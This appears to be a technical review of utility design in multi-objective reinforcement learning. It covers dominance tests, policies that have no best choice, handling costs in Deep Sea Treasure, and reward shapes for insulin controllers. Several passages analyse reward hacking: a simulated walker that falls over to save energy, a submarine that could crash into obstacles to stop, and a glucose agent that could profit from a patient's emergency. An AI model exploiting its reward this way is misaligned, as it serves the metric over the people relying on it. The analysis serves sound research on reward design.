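With two or more objectives, someone with a strictly increasing utility function may not prefer a policy that passes this test, contrary to what Rodriguez-Soto writes. Suppose the passenger awards points for speed ($x_1$) and comfort ($x_2$). Policy G gives (11, 0) or (0, 11) with equal probability, and policy H gives (10, 10) or (0, 0) with equal probability. G passes the test against H at every pair of thresholds. But a passenger whose utility is $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2/10$, which is strictly increasing for positive points, gets 11 from G and an average of 15 from H.

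Röpke and colleagues, whose earlier example was the patient with two treatment plans, include the missing condition in their theorem for two objectives:

$$\frac{\partial^2 u(x_1, x_2)}{\partial x_1\, \partial x_2} \le 0$$

This means that extra comfort is worth no more on a fast journey than on a slow one. Someone who meets the condition would rather have one good thing for certain than gamble on getting both or neither. The passenger who prefers H doesn't meet it, because she enjoys speed more when she is comfortable. Their patient doesn't meet it either, because her utility is the product of effectiveness and comfort. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the test will keep the plan she wants, although it happens to do so here.

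Hayes and colleagues also state the condition, but they present a second test as equivalent to it. The second test compares the probabilities of *beating* each vector. The two tests give different results for G and H, since half of H's journeys beat (5, 5) and none of G's do.

A safer definition starts from the utility functions. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Cai, Zhang and colleagues, defines one distribution as dominating another if its expected utility is at least as high for every non-decreasing utility function. G does not dominate H in this sense. The paper proves that a policy that is best for some strictly increasing utility function is never dominated. The idea behind the proof is to pair the outcomes of two policies so that each outcome of the dominating policy is at least as good as its partner. The earlier dominance proof then applies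 to each pair.

Stochastic dominance leaves the company with far more policies than Pareto dominance does. Röpke and colleagues generated random decision problems with two objectives, five of each size, and computed the distributional undominated set, the policies that no other policy dominates by their version of the first test. They then counted how many of these remained when mixtures of other policies could also rule them out, and how many were on the Pareto front or the convex hull.

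| Problem size | Policies in the set, on average | Remaining after the mixture test | On the Pareto front | On the convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (5 states) | 13 | 96% | 40% | 36% |
| Medium (10 states) | 372 | 61% | 6% | 3% |
| Large (15 states) | 639 | 53% | 3% | 1% |

A passenger can't sensibly choose among 639 policies, and the mixture test still leaves more than 300. These counts come from random problems, and the researchers expect real ones to have more structure.

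None of these definitions helps the passenger with an ideal speed. If A always gives (60, 7) and B always gives (50, 6), A dominates B under all of them, so the company still discards B, her favourite.

### When there is no best policy

A policy that is the best for a strictly increasing function must be on the Pareto front. It is tempting to conclude that the front contains a best policy for every such function, but there may be no best policy at all. Rodriguez-Soto gives an example with two actions, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the utility function

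$$u(x, y) = \frac{x}{2} + y + \mathbf{1}_{x>0},$$

where the last term is 1 if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the first action with probability $p$ has the value vector $(p, 1-p)$. Under SER its utility is $2 - p/2$ if $p$ is positive, so a smaller $p$ is always better. At $p = 0$ the bonus disappears and utility drops to 1. The agent can get as close to 2 as it likes but never reaches it.

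The jump at zero causes the problem. Rodriguez-Soto proves that, under SER, a continuous utility function has a best policy from any given starting state in a finite problem. The available value vectors form a closed and bounded set, so a continuous utility function reaches a maximum on it, as it did for the shopper. This result doesn't require monotonicity. The passenger with an ideal speed has a continuous utility function, so a best policy exists for her, even though an algorithm that relies on dominance may discard it. In practice the jump may not matter much, since $p = 0.01$ already gives 1.995.

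The best policy at the start of a journey may not be the best partway through. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the first leg earns (1, 0), and the agent then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). The utility function is $\sqrt{x^2+1} + y/20$, which is smooth and strictly increasing for positive $x$. From the start, the totals are (3, 20) and (4, 1), worth about 4.16 and 4.17, so the agent should plan to take the second option. After the first leg, counting only the rewards still to come, the options are worth about 3.24 and 3.21, so it should take the first. No policy, even a randomized one, is best at both points.

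This conflict arises only because the second calculation leaves out the return from the first leg. If the passenger cares about the whole journey, the car should add that return back in, and the ranking is then the same at both points. Cai and colleagues' algorithm does this by including the return so far in the state. If the passenger cares only about the rest of the journey, her preference changes on the way, and no policy suits her throughout.

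Rodriguez-Soto shows that, under SER, one policy is best in every state if $u$ is a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum, because such a function ranks policies exactly as the weighted sum does. Under ESR, only the weighted sum, possibly plus a constant, has this guarantee, because making the function nonlinear changes the passenger's attitude to risk.

Jumps in the utility function can also leave an agent with no best policy under ESR. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1000), and each later reward counts for a tenth of the one before. Its utility is the sum of the two totals if both are positive, and is negative otherwise, so the agent needs to choose (1, 0) at some point. Doing so on the first step gives a utility of about 112, on the second 1,011, and on the third 1,101, so it is always better to wait one more step. But if the agent waits forever,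 its utility is negative. Rodriguez-Soto says that all policies that ignore the time have negative utility. This is a slip, since choosing (1, 0) with a small fixed probability at each step does very well. But a smaller positive probability always does better, so there is still no best policy.

Rodriguez-Soto also claims that continuity is enough under ESR, given an unproven assumption about which returns are attainable, and that the best policy can be stationary, meaning that its choices depend only on the current state. The claim about stationary policies is too strong. Suppose that the two actions are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), that rewards count half as much at each step as at the one before, and that utility is the smaller of the two totals. Taking the first action once and the second from then on is certain to give (1, 1), the best possible result because the totals always add up to 2.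 A stationary policy either repeats one action, for a utility of 0, or chooses at random and has zero probability of getting (1, 1), so the best policy has to keep track of time. The assumption about returns holds here, since random choices can produce any split of the 2.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point with a delivery truck that serves two clients. A truck that always makes the same choice neglects one client, so it has to keep a record of which client it has served.

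### A reference point that is too low

Rodriguez-Soto also uses the Chebyshev function, another spelling of the Tchebycheff function. In its plain form, without the small extra term that makes it strictly increasing below the reference point, it is

$$\psi(\mathbf{x}) = -\max_i\, w_i\,\lvert r_i - x_i \rvert,$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the reference point and $\mathbf{w}$ the weights. He describes it as monotonically increasing and applies it to the journey with two legs, with the reference point (3.5, 20) and weights of 1 and 1/19. From the start, the vectors (3, 20) and (4, 1) score −0.5 and −1. After the first leg, (2, 20) and (3, 1) score −1.5 and −1. So the first option is better from the start and the second is better later, and no policy without randomness is the best at both points.

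But the function isn't monotonic in this example. It gives (3.5, 20) a score of 0 and (4, 20) a score of −0.5, so raising the first objective lowers utility. For a Tchebycheff function to be monotonic, its reference point must be at least as high as every reachable value, and here one of the agent's two policies reaches 4 on the first objective.

The example still works without the absolute value. The function becomes $-\max_i w_i(r_i - x_i)$, which is weakly increasing everywhere, and all four scores stay the same. But modelling a passenger with an ideal speed requires the absolute value, because it penalises going too fast. A company that uses the function to describe such a target can't also discard dominated policies on the grounds that more is better.

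## A treasure-hunting submarine and its travel time

A minus sign doesn't help with a passenger's ideal speed, but for most costs, less is better. The operator of a hydroelectric reservoir, one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, wants more energy, smaller irrigation deficits and less risk of flooding. If she uses a weighted sum, she can simply enter the deficits and the risk as negative numbers. Other utility functions can fail badly with negative numbers, as a standard test problem called Deep Sea Treasure illustrates.

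Peter Vamplew and others proposed the Deep Sea Treasure problem in 2011. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves one cell at a time. Treasures lie on the sea floor, and the more valuable ones are farther away. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) describes two rewards for each step. The time reward is always −1. The treasure reward is 0 unless the submarine reaches a treasure, when it equals the treasure's value and the dive ends. The dive also ends after 1,000 steps if the submarine has found nothing.

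*Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the ten original values and notes that the shortest routes to them make up the Pareto front.

| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on the shortest route | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |

Nothing in the problem is random, so a submarine that takes the shortest route to the treasure worth 50 always gets the return (50, −14).

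### What the minus sign preserves

Minimising time and maximising minus time rank dives in the same order, because $c_1 < c_2$ exactly when $-c_1 > -c_2$ for any two times $c_1$ and $c_2$. The Pareto front also stays the same, since 14 steps are still better than 17 when we write the times as −14 and −17. All ten treasures are on the front, because each one takes longer to reach than the one before.

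Changing the sign also preserves the ranking of routes by average time, since the average of $-c$ is minus the average of $c$. Taking the reciprocal also turns "less is better" into "more is better", but it can change this ranking. Suppose one route always takes 14 steps, and another takes 10 or 20 with equal probability. The second is slower on average, but its average reciprocal is 0.075 and the first's is about 0.071, so an agent that maximises the average of 1/time prefers the slower route.

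The utility function does have to change. If $w(x, c)$ is the owner's utility from treasure $x$ and time $c$, the function that takes $y = -c$ instead is

$$u(x, y) = w(x, -y).$$

The function $u$ gives every dive the same utility as $w$, and it rises with $y$ if $w$ falls with $c$. For example, if the owner wants as much treasure per step as possible, $w$ is $x/c$ and $u$ is $x/(-y)$. Both give about 3.6 for the treasure worth 50 and 6.5 for the one worth 124, the highest value for any treasure.

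The formula gives misleading scores if travel time is entered as a negative number, such as −14 instead of 14, and nothing else is changed. The treasure worth 124 then scores −6.5, and the highest-scoring of the ten treasures is the one worth 3, at −0.6. A dive that runs out of time without finding anything scores 0/(−1000) = 0, which is higher than the score for any treasure.

### Why a weighted sum isn't enough here

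A designer could avoid all this by using only weighted sums, but *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the original problem has only two policies in its convex coverage set, the ones that fetch the treasures worth 1 and 124. The submarine should go for the 124 if its owner would give up less than about 6.8 units of treasure to save a step, and otherwise take the 1 next to the start. The front is concave, as *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) points out, so no weights make the submarine stop at any treasure in between.

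So an owner whose favourite is the treasure worth 50 needs a non-linear utility function, and an obvious choice is a product.

### Products, logarithms and geometric means

Multiplying objectives together can break monotonicity even when every objective is a cost. Hayes and colleagues describe the control of a wet clutch, where engineers want to minimise both the time it takes to engage and the loss of torque. Suppose the designer makes both costs negative, so that higher scores are better, and one controller scores (−2, −3) while another scores (−1, −1). The second is better on both objectives, but the product falls from 6 to 1, so changing the signs has broken monotonicity.

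If utility is treasure × (−time), it correctly falls as the submarine takes longer, but it also falls as the treasure becomes more valuable. At 14 steps, a treasure worth 50 scores −700, while one worth 24 would score −336. The best policy is again to find nothing, for a utility of 0, although Cassimon and colleagues prove that a dive that finds a treasure always dominates one that runs out of time. They also propose a harder version of the problem with fuel as a third objective. If a designer multiplied treasure by minus time and minus fuel, the two minus signs would cancel, and utility would rise as the submarine used more time and fuel.

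Logarithms fail more visibly, because the logarithm of −14 isn't a real number. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, ran into negative values while optimising sums of logarithms, and they replaced the logarithm with

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} \log x, & x \ge 1, \\ -\tfrac{1}{2}(x-2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}, & x < 1. \end{cases}$$

The two pieces meet at 1 with the same slope, and the function is strictly increasing everywhere. But it would be a poor way to handle the submarine's time. With the utility $g(\text{treasure}) + g(-\text{time})$, the treasure worth 1 scores −4 and the one worth 124 scores about −215, because $g$ falls steeply below zero. The function is monotonic, but its trade-off between treasure and time comes from a patch that keeps the computation running, not from asking the owner what they prefer.

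The geometric mean has the same problem as the product. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, use it to encourage balance between objectives. They avoid negative numbers by requiring each step's rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which they call a normalisation. Multiplying an objective by a positive constant doesn't affect which policy is chosen, because it changes every policy's geometric mean by the same factor. But adding a constant, which is needed to make a cost positive, can change the choice.

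In their own example, a taxi with three time steps left can earn (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) from rides in two neighbourhoods, and (1, 1) has the highest geometric mean. If we add 2 to every total, the vectors become (5, 2), (3, 3) and (2, 4), with products of 10, 9 and 8. Now (5, 2) ranks highest, so the taxi serves only the first neighbourhood.

### Budget minus cost

The usual fix is to subtract the travel time from a time limit. If the owner allows 20 steps, her utility is treasure × (20 − time), where the second factor is the number of steps left.

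| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure × (−time) | −1 | −6 | −15 | −35 | −64 | −144 | −312 | −700 | −1,258 | −2,356 |
| Treasure × (20 − time) | 19 | 34 | 45 | 65 | 96 | 176 | 168 | **300** | 222 | 124 |
| Treasure × (30 − time) | 29 | 54 | 75 | 115 | 176 | 336 | 408 | 800 | 962 | **1,364** |

With a budget of 20 steps, the submarine fetches the treasure worth 50, which no weighted sum could select. With a budget of 30, it fetches the one worth 124. Its choice changes between budgets of 22 and 23 steps.

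The budget is therefore part of the owner's preferences. At (50, −14), saving a step is worth about 8.3 units of treasure to an owner with a budget of 20, but only about 3.1 to one with a budget of 30. A designer who sets a large budget as a precaution reduces the weight that time has in the submarine's decisions.

But a submarine can exceed a small budget. Although the ten shortest routes each take at most 19 steps, an untrained submarine wanders and may take far longer. If it arrives after 25 steps, the treasure worth 124 scores −620 and the one worth 1 scores −5, so more treasure is worse past the budget, just as it was without a budget. A budget of 1,000 would cover every possible dive, but it would always select the treasure worth 124.

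The designer can replace a negative remainder with zero, so that late treasure is worthless instead of harmful. The function is then weakly increasing, but a submarine that is always late learns nothing about which treasure is better. Another option is treasure × 0.8^time, which is positive however late the treasure is found and rises as time falls. The treasure worth 50 also scores highest under this function (2.20, against 2.15 for the one worth 16).

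These choices apply when the owner judges each dive separately (ESR). Under SER, the submarine can do better by choosing at random. Going for the treasures worth 1 and 124 equally often gives an average of (62.5, −10), which has a utility of 625 with a budget of 20.

The designer must also subtract the time from the budget only once, at the end of the dive. Mertens and colleagues say the default in ordinary reinforcement learning is to apply the utility function at every step. If she did that with a budget of 20, every step before the last would score 0 × 19 = 0, and the last would score the treasure's value × 19. The length of the dive would not affect the total score, so the submarine could take any route to the treasure worth 124 and score the same.

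Adding a constant to each step's reward is just as risky. If the designer adds 2 to a time reward of −1, each step brings +1, and the submarine earns more by taking longer. Peng and colleagues avoid this because their runs all have the same number of steps, so the constant adds the same amount to every total. In a dive fixed at 1,000 steps, their scaling could give 0 for each step before the submarine finishes and 1 for each step after. The total would be 1,000 minus the travel time, so the scaling would implicitly set a time budget of 1,000 steps.

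A submarine with a time budget has to keep a record of the time it has used, just as the delivery truck with two clients has to keep a record of its own. Suppose a current delays the submarine by five steps at the start. With 15 of its 20 steps left, the treasure worth 16 scores 96 and the one worth 50 scores only 50, so it should change its plan. Under a weighted sum, it should keep its original plan, because the delay lowers every treasure's score by the same amount. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, a 2022 work on the same benchmark, describes an agent that ignores the time already used when it works out whether its next actions will exceed a time limit.

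Vamplew and Foale (2026) add in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that, with most non-linear utility functions, an agent still needs this record after training unless, for example, its environment is fully deterministic. A clock is enough to record time, but to record fuel use or damage, the owner may need sensors that were available only in the laboratory.

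### A walker that saved energy by falling over

Kim and colleagues used a ratio with a cost in it to train a simulated two-legged walker. The walker learned from a fixed set of recorded movements, and each run lasted up to 500 steps. It ended early if the walker's torso got too low, too high or too far from upright. The aim was to cover distance efficiently, so they divided a score for forward movement, $R$, by the energy used, $C$, and averaged the result over runs:

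$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R^{\rho}}{C^{1-\rho}}\right]$$

A low $\rho$ puts most of the weight on saving energy. The benchmark they started from set the walker's energy reward at each step to 5 minus the energy used. They undid the sign change so that the denominator would be a positive measure of energy used, not energy saved.

At $\rho = 0.1$ the walker frequently collapsed. Kim and colleagues call this a "drop-and-die" exploit, because falling ends the run early and stops the walker from using energy. Falling can raise the utility. If the walker moves steadily and falls halfway through the run, both $R$ and $C$ are halved. Halving $R$ lowers the utility by about 7%, while halving $C$ raises it by about 87%, so falling multiplies the utility by about 1.74. At $\rho = 0.5$ the two effects cancel.

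The signs were right, since utility rose with forward movement and fell with energy used. But when Kim and colleagues undid the benchmark's sign change, they also removed the constant 5, which had rewarded the walker for each step it stayed up. The score for forward movement still contained a survival bonus, but it had very little weight at $\rho = 0.1$. They used the same ratio for a simulated cheetah, which they don't list among the animals whose runs end early, and they report no collapse for it.

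Their repair was to add a third score for posture. At each step it ranges from −2 at the limits of height and tilt to 2 when the walker is upright at the right height. With $R_s$ for the total posture score, the new objective was

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R^{\rho}}{C^{1-\rho}}\right] + \log\left(\mathbb{E}\left[R_s\right] - 400\right),$$

where the second term drops steeply as the average posture score gets close to 400. Kim and colleagues report that the walker stopped collapsing. They also measured how well each training method did on the original ratio, without the posture term:

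| Training method | Ratio at $\rho = 0.1$ | Ratio at $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio only, ESR-IQL | 0.128 ± 0.120 | 4.136 ± 0.728 |
| Ratio only, ESR-DICE | 0.107 ± 0.060 | 4.432 ± 1.270 |
| Ratio and posture, AETDICE | 0.330 ± 0.043 | 4.456 ± 0.826 |

In the first column, the walker trained only on the ratio scored less than half as much as the one that also had to keep its posture, though it should have scored at least as high. The collapsing walkers therefore can't have been maximizing the ratio. In principle, a walker could get an enormous score by going limp at once, because the ratio grows without limit as energy use approaches zero, but the recorded movements probably contained little to learn this from. So some of the improvement may come from easier training, and not only from closing off the exploit.

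The safety threshold of 400 is also looser than Kim and colleagues describe. They call it 80% of the highest possible posture score, but a walker can earn up to 2 points a step, or 1,000 in a run, so it is only 40%. Because the threshold applies to the average across runs, a walker that stands perfectly in half of its runs and falls immediately in the other half would pass with 500. They don't say how often the walkers fell with or without the posture term.

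Cassimon and colleagues noticed a similar loophole in their version of the submarine problem. The submarine uses fuel to speed up and slow down, but hitting an obstacle stops it without using any fuel, so an agent might learn to hit obstacles in order to stop.

### Costs that shouldn't go to zero

A walker needs some energy to stay on its feet, but the minus sign on energy is still correct. If two walkers go equally far and are equally steady, the one that uses less energy is better. The designers had left out steadiness, and once they added it, they could still treat energy as something to minimize.

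Maintenance is a harder case than travel time. Suppose the submarine's owner counts hours of maintenance as a negative objective. If neglect sometimes makes the submarine break down during a dive, skimping on maintenance lowers the average treasure, so the minus sign is safe. But if the hull wears out over a year and each run is a single dive, the returns don't include the damage. A policy with no maintenance that returns (50, 0) then dominates one with two hours of maintenance that returns (50, −2), and the algorithm discards the policy the owner would have wanted. She could fix this by making each run a year long or adding the hull's condition as an objective. If she can do neither, more maintenance is better only up to a point, given the objectives the agent has, so neither a plus nor a minus sign is right.

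The same applies to caution. In Deep Sea Treasure, bumping into something only wastes a step, so the submarine has no reason to keep its distance. A collision could damage a real submarine, and an owner who penalised distance from the rocks would encourage it to travel too close to them. If damage and time are both objectives, she can leave distance out and let the agent work out how much to keep.

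Sometimes adding objectives won't help, because people want an intermediate amount of something for its own sake. For example, the submarine might carry tourists who have paid for a tour of about 14 steps. They would feel cheated by a shorter tour and bored by a longer one, even if the treasure, fuel and risk were all the same. Neither maximizing nor minimizing travel time would suit them, so the designer has to reward closeness to 14 steps, much as a blood sugar controller rewards closeness to a healthy level.

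## Blood sugar kept within a range

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose), so they have to inject it or get it from a pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years. Too much makes glucose drop too low, which can quickly cause confusion, seizures, coma or death. Doctors usually want glucose to stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the unit of every reading below. An automated insulin system has a sensor that measures glucose, a pump, and a controller that chooses the dose.

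If glucose itself is the objective, neither maximizing nor minimizing it works. Suppose three controllers hold a patient's glucose steady at 50, 120 and 250 mg/dL. Only the controller that holds it at 120 is acceptable, but maximizing glucose selects the one at 250 and minimizing it selects the one at 50.

Some objectives look single-peaked only because their side effects aren't counted as separate objectives. Khatamsaz, Wagner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Autonomous Experimentation* that engineers designing an alloy don't always want to maximize or minimize a property, because pushing it past a threshold adds cost and worsens conflicting properties. If cost and the conflicting properties are also objectives, the first property's benefit levels off, and more of it is still no worse. In principle, a designer could treat glucose the same way and list its harms as separate objectives.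 But eye damage takes years to appear, so no training run would record it, and the designer has to penalize high glucose directly.

### Closeness as the objective

The usual repair replaces glucose, $g$, with its closeness to a target, $h(g)$, which is highest at the target and falls on both sides. If $\mathbf{y}$ stands for the other objectives, such as minus the insulin used, the patient's utility is

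$$u(g, \mathbf{y}) = w\big(h(g), \mathbf{y}\big),$$

where $w$ increases with $h$. Utility still rises and then falls as glucose increases, but it always rises with closeness. A designer who uses closeness as the objective can therefore discard dominated policies again.

This works only if two readings with the same closeness under $h$ are equally good for the patient, and a closer reading is better for her whatever the levels of the other objectives.

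The table compares five shapes for $h$, with a target of 120, a width of 30 and a range of 70 to 180. These and the other numbers in this section's worked examples are illustrative, not clinical. The notation $[x]_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Shape | Formula | 50 | 140 | 190 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $\exp\left(-(g-120)^2/(2\cdot 30^2)\right)$ | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
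| Negative square | $-\left((g-120)/30\right)^2$ | −5.4 | −0.4 | −5.4 | −36 |
| Absolute distance | $-\lvert g-120\rvert/30$ | −2.3 | −0.7 | −2.3 | −6 |
| Flat top, falling sides | $-\left([70-g]_+ + [g-180]_+\right)/30$ | −0.7 | 0 | −0.3 | −4 |
| Flat top, unequal sides | $-\left(3[70-g]_+ + [g-180]_+\right)/30$ | −2 | 0 | −0.3 | −4 |

The first three shapes rank single readings identically, because each depends only on the distance from 120 and falls as that distance grows. Their rankings can differ once the designer adds up several readings or trades glucose off against something else.

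A patient whose glucose stays at 70 and one whose readings alternate between 40 and 100 have the same average absolute distance from the target. The average negative square is −2.8 for the steady patient and −3.8 for the alternating one. But the average Gaussian score is higher for the alternating patient, at 0.41 compared with 0.25, although 40 is dangerously low. The Gaussian flattens out far from the target, so falling from 70 to 40 lowers the score by less than rising from 70 to 100 raises it.

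### Width, slope and limits

The same flattening can make a Gaussian hard to learn from. The reward goes up by about 0.19 when glucose falls from 150 to 140, but by less than one ten-millionth when it falls from 300 to 290. An agent that has already learned the effects of its doses will still lower the patient's glucose from 300, because it expects higher rewards later, but an untrained agent gets almost no sign that it is moving in the right direction.

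With a wider bell, lowering a very high reading raises the score more, but readings nearer the target are penalized less. With a width of 60, going from 300 to 290 adds 0.007, but a reading of 50 now scores 0.51, about half the maximum. The negative squared distance is steepest far from the target, so a few very high readings can outweigh the rest of the day. The negative absolute distance is equally steep at every distance from the target.

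A designer can also remove the slope by accident. In *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, the reward between 80 and 180 is minus the square of the relative distance from 120, so it is −0.25 at 180. Outside that range it is always −10. This drop gives the agent a strong reason to stay in range, but readings of 181 and 400 get the same reward, as do readings of 79 and 30.

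All these shapes reach a maximum when blood sugar is exactly on target. *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions* requires a maximum so that no single objective can dominate the rest, but it sets no minimum, so an unacceptable outcome can have a utility of minus infinity. A Gaussian utility can't fall below zero. If the sensor takes a reading every five minutes, one reading can therefore lower the day's average utility by at most 1/288, even if it shows a fatally low blood sugar level.

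Rewards that are never positive can also lead an agent to end a run early, as with the simulated walker that fell over to save energy. In *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) considered using the negative of a risk index as the reward. They rejected it because an agent could then score higher by letting the patient reach an emergency, which ends the run.

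By the paper's figures, a run in which the patient collapsed early would score higher than a well-managed day. A run is one day of 480 steps, and the median virtual patient had a risk index of 5.77, so a well-managed day would total about −2,770. If the patient collapsed within the first hour, the run would end within 20 steps. Even at a risk index of 100 for each step, which corresponds to a glucose level of 20 or 600, the total would be only −2,000.

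*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) penalizes dangerous lows with a reward of −15,000 whenever predicted glucose is 39 or lower. A penalty that large would remove the temptation here. Zhao and colleagues find that a wide range of rewards works badly in training, so they argue against very large penalties and keep every reward between 0 and 1. The agent then earns something for each step that treatment continues. Adding a constant to each step's reward was a mistake for the submarine because its owner wanted short dives, but it is appropriate here because the patient wants to stay alive.

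### Why the low side should be steeper

A symmetric bell-shaped utility function centered on 120 mg/dL gives readings of 20 and 220 the same score. A reading of 20 can be fatal within minutes, while many people with diabetes reach 220 after a meal. The controller can correct a high reading with more insulin, but it can't remove insulin it has already given. As Zhao and colleagues note, most lows improve only when the patient eats.

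One way to make the sides unequal is to change the scale before measuring the distance. *Optimal regulation of blood glucose level in Type I diabetes* uses a blood glucose index that Kovatchev and others proposed:

$$\text{BGI}(g) = 10\left(1.509\left((\ln g)^{1.084} - 5.3811\right)\right)^2$$

The index is zero at a reading of about 112.5, and a higher index means more risk. The logarithm stretches the low end of the scale, where a small change matters more. The index is about 7.7 at readings of both 70 and 180, and about 22 at both 50 and 250. On the stretched scale, the negative of the index is a downward-opening parabola.

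Alternatively, the designer can set the two slopes directly. *GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that peaks at 100 when glucose is 125 mg/dL and falls linearly to zero at 70 and 180. It then falls by 7 for each mg/dL below 70, but by only 2 for each mg/dL above 180. Readings of 50 and 250 both score −140, so this reward and the index agree on that comparison.

They don't agree with every other design. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) counts hours outside the range:

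$$R = -3\,T_{<70} - 2\,T_{>250} - T_{180\text{–}250}$$

This formula penalizes an hour at 65 three times as heavily as an hour at 240, whereas the blood glucose index rates 240 as about twice as risky as 65. These designers all agree that glucose can be too low or too high, but they disagree on how to weigh one danger against the other. Khamesian and colleagues say there is no universally accepted reward function for diabetes.

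### A bell on each reading or on the average

The designer also has to decide whether to apply the bell to each reading or to the average. Suppose one patient's glucose alternates between 50 and 190, and another's stays at 140. With the Gaussian from the table, the scores are:

| Patient | Average glucose | Bell on the average | Average of the bell on each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating between 50 and 190 | 120 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
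| Steady at 140 | 140 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A bell on the average gives the alternating patient a perfect score, although she is never within the range. A bell on each reading correctly favours the steady patient. The negative square makes the reason easy to see, because for any target $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g-t)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[g]-t\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(g).$$

The left side is the average penalty when the designer penalises each reading. The first term on the right is the penalty on the average reading, which leaves out the variance. For the alternating patient, the penalty on the average reading is 0 and the variance is 4,900. For the steady patient, the penalty is 400 and the variance is 0.

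If the reward at each step is glucose itself and the designer applies a bell to the run's average, no later step can recover the missing information. The bell has to go into the reward, before any adding up. The agent's return is then its total closeness, and more of that is better. (A target set on the total reward itself, such as enough food for a day, raises separate problems.)

Long gaps between readings can have a similar effect to averaging. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* treats the night as a single eight-hour step and estimates the time outside the range from ten evenly spaced points between the glucose levels at its start and end. If both levels are 120, the estimate is zero, even though a real patient could have dropped to 50 at three in the morning.

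Even when each reading is scored, we still need to look at how the scores are distributed. A controller may have a good average score because most patients are fine, while a few have dangerously low blood sugar for hours.

### Shortfall and excess as two costs

Instead of combining both dangers in one bell, the designer can keep them as two objectives, minus the average shortfall below 70 and minus the average excess above 180:

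$$\left(-\mathbb{E}\big[[70-g]_+\big],\; -\mathbb{E}\big[[g-180]_+\big]\right)$$

More of each is better, because a value closer to zero means less time outside the range or smaller deviations from it. The alternating patient's vector is (−10, −5) and the steady patient's is (0, 0), so the steady patient's controller dominates. The designer has to measure shortfall and excess at each reading, because an average of 120 is within the range and would give zero for both.

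With separate objectives for shortfall and excess, nobody has to decide in advance how much worse lows are than highs. Suppose three controllers have the vectors (−0.2, −12), (−1, −6) and (−4, −5). None dominates another, so the designer keeps all three. A patient who counts a unit of shortfall as three units of excess should pick the second, which has the lowest weighted total at 9, against 12.6 for the first and 17 for the third. A patient who counts it as ten, perhaps because she lives alone and nobody would find her if she passed out, should pick the first. A designer who had already merged the objectives at three to one might have offered her only the second.

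However, the shortfall and excess still depend on the limits of 70 and 180. Both are zero at readings of 120 and 175, so they can't represent a preference for 120 over 175.

### Tests on virtual patients

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, penalise the square of glucose's distance below or above the range, with a larger weight on distances below it. They also penalise large doses and sudden changes of dose. Every five minutes, their controller predicts the next hour of glucose under many possible dosing plans, chooses the plan with the lowest total penalty and gives its first dose. This method is called model predictive control.

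In a test on ten virtual patients, the controller kept glucose in range 77.6% of the time on average, and glucose was below range 3.8% of the time. These results meet the usual goals of at least 70% and less than 4%. But the worst-off fifth of patients spent 11.0% of the time below range, or about 2.6 hours a day. Another comparison in the same paper gives 7.3% for this controller. When 5% of sensor readings went missing at random, the worst-off fifth's time below range rose to 37.4%.

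Part of the improvement over a simpler version came from changing how the controller averages simulated outcomes. Zhang and colleagues simulate each plan under several disturbances, such as sensor errors. When the controller ranked plans by their mean cost, the worst-off fifth spent 18.4% of the time below range. That fell to 11.0% when the controller averaged only the worst 20% of simulated outcomes and added a penalty for variable predictions. The penalties for low and high glucose did not change between versions.

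Zhao and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of 30 virtual patients through reinforcement learning. Their reward starts from the risk index, which they scale and square:

$$r = \left(1 - \frac{\text{RI}}{180}\right)^2$$

They halve this reward outside the range of 70 to 180 and set it to zero below 50. If their index matches Kovatchev's, which has the same zero point, the reward is 1 at 112.5, still about 0.92 at 180, and 0.46 just above 180. So the bell is nearly flat inside the range, and most of the incentive comes from the drops at the edges.

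The median virtual patient was in range 87.45% of the time and below range 0.75% of the time. No patient had a severe low in ten days of testing, but about 30% were above range for roughly a fifth of the day or more. A standard controller that received meal information kept the median patient in range 76.53% of the time. The agents needed more than 4,000 simulated days of training per patient, equivalent to over a decade.

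Neither result shows much about the shape of the reward, because a controller with a poor reward and good safety rules might look just as safe. Zhao and colleagues also use a safety module, which changes the agent's doses according to the time of day and the trend in glucose, and stops insulin when glucose is below 80. Zhang and colleagues limit the size of each dose and how fast it can change, and in the run they analysed, these limits altered every dose the controller proposed.

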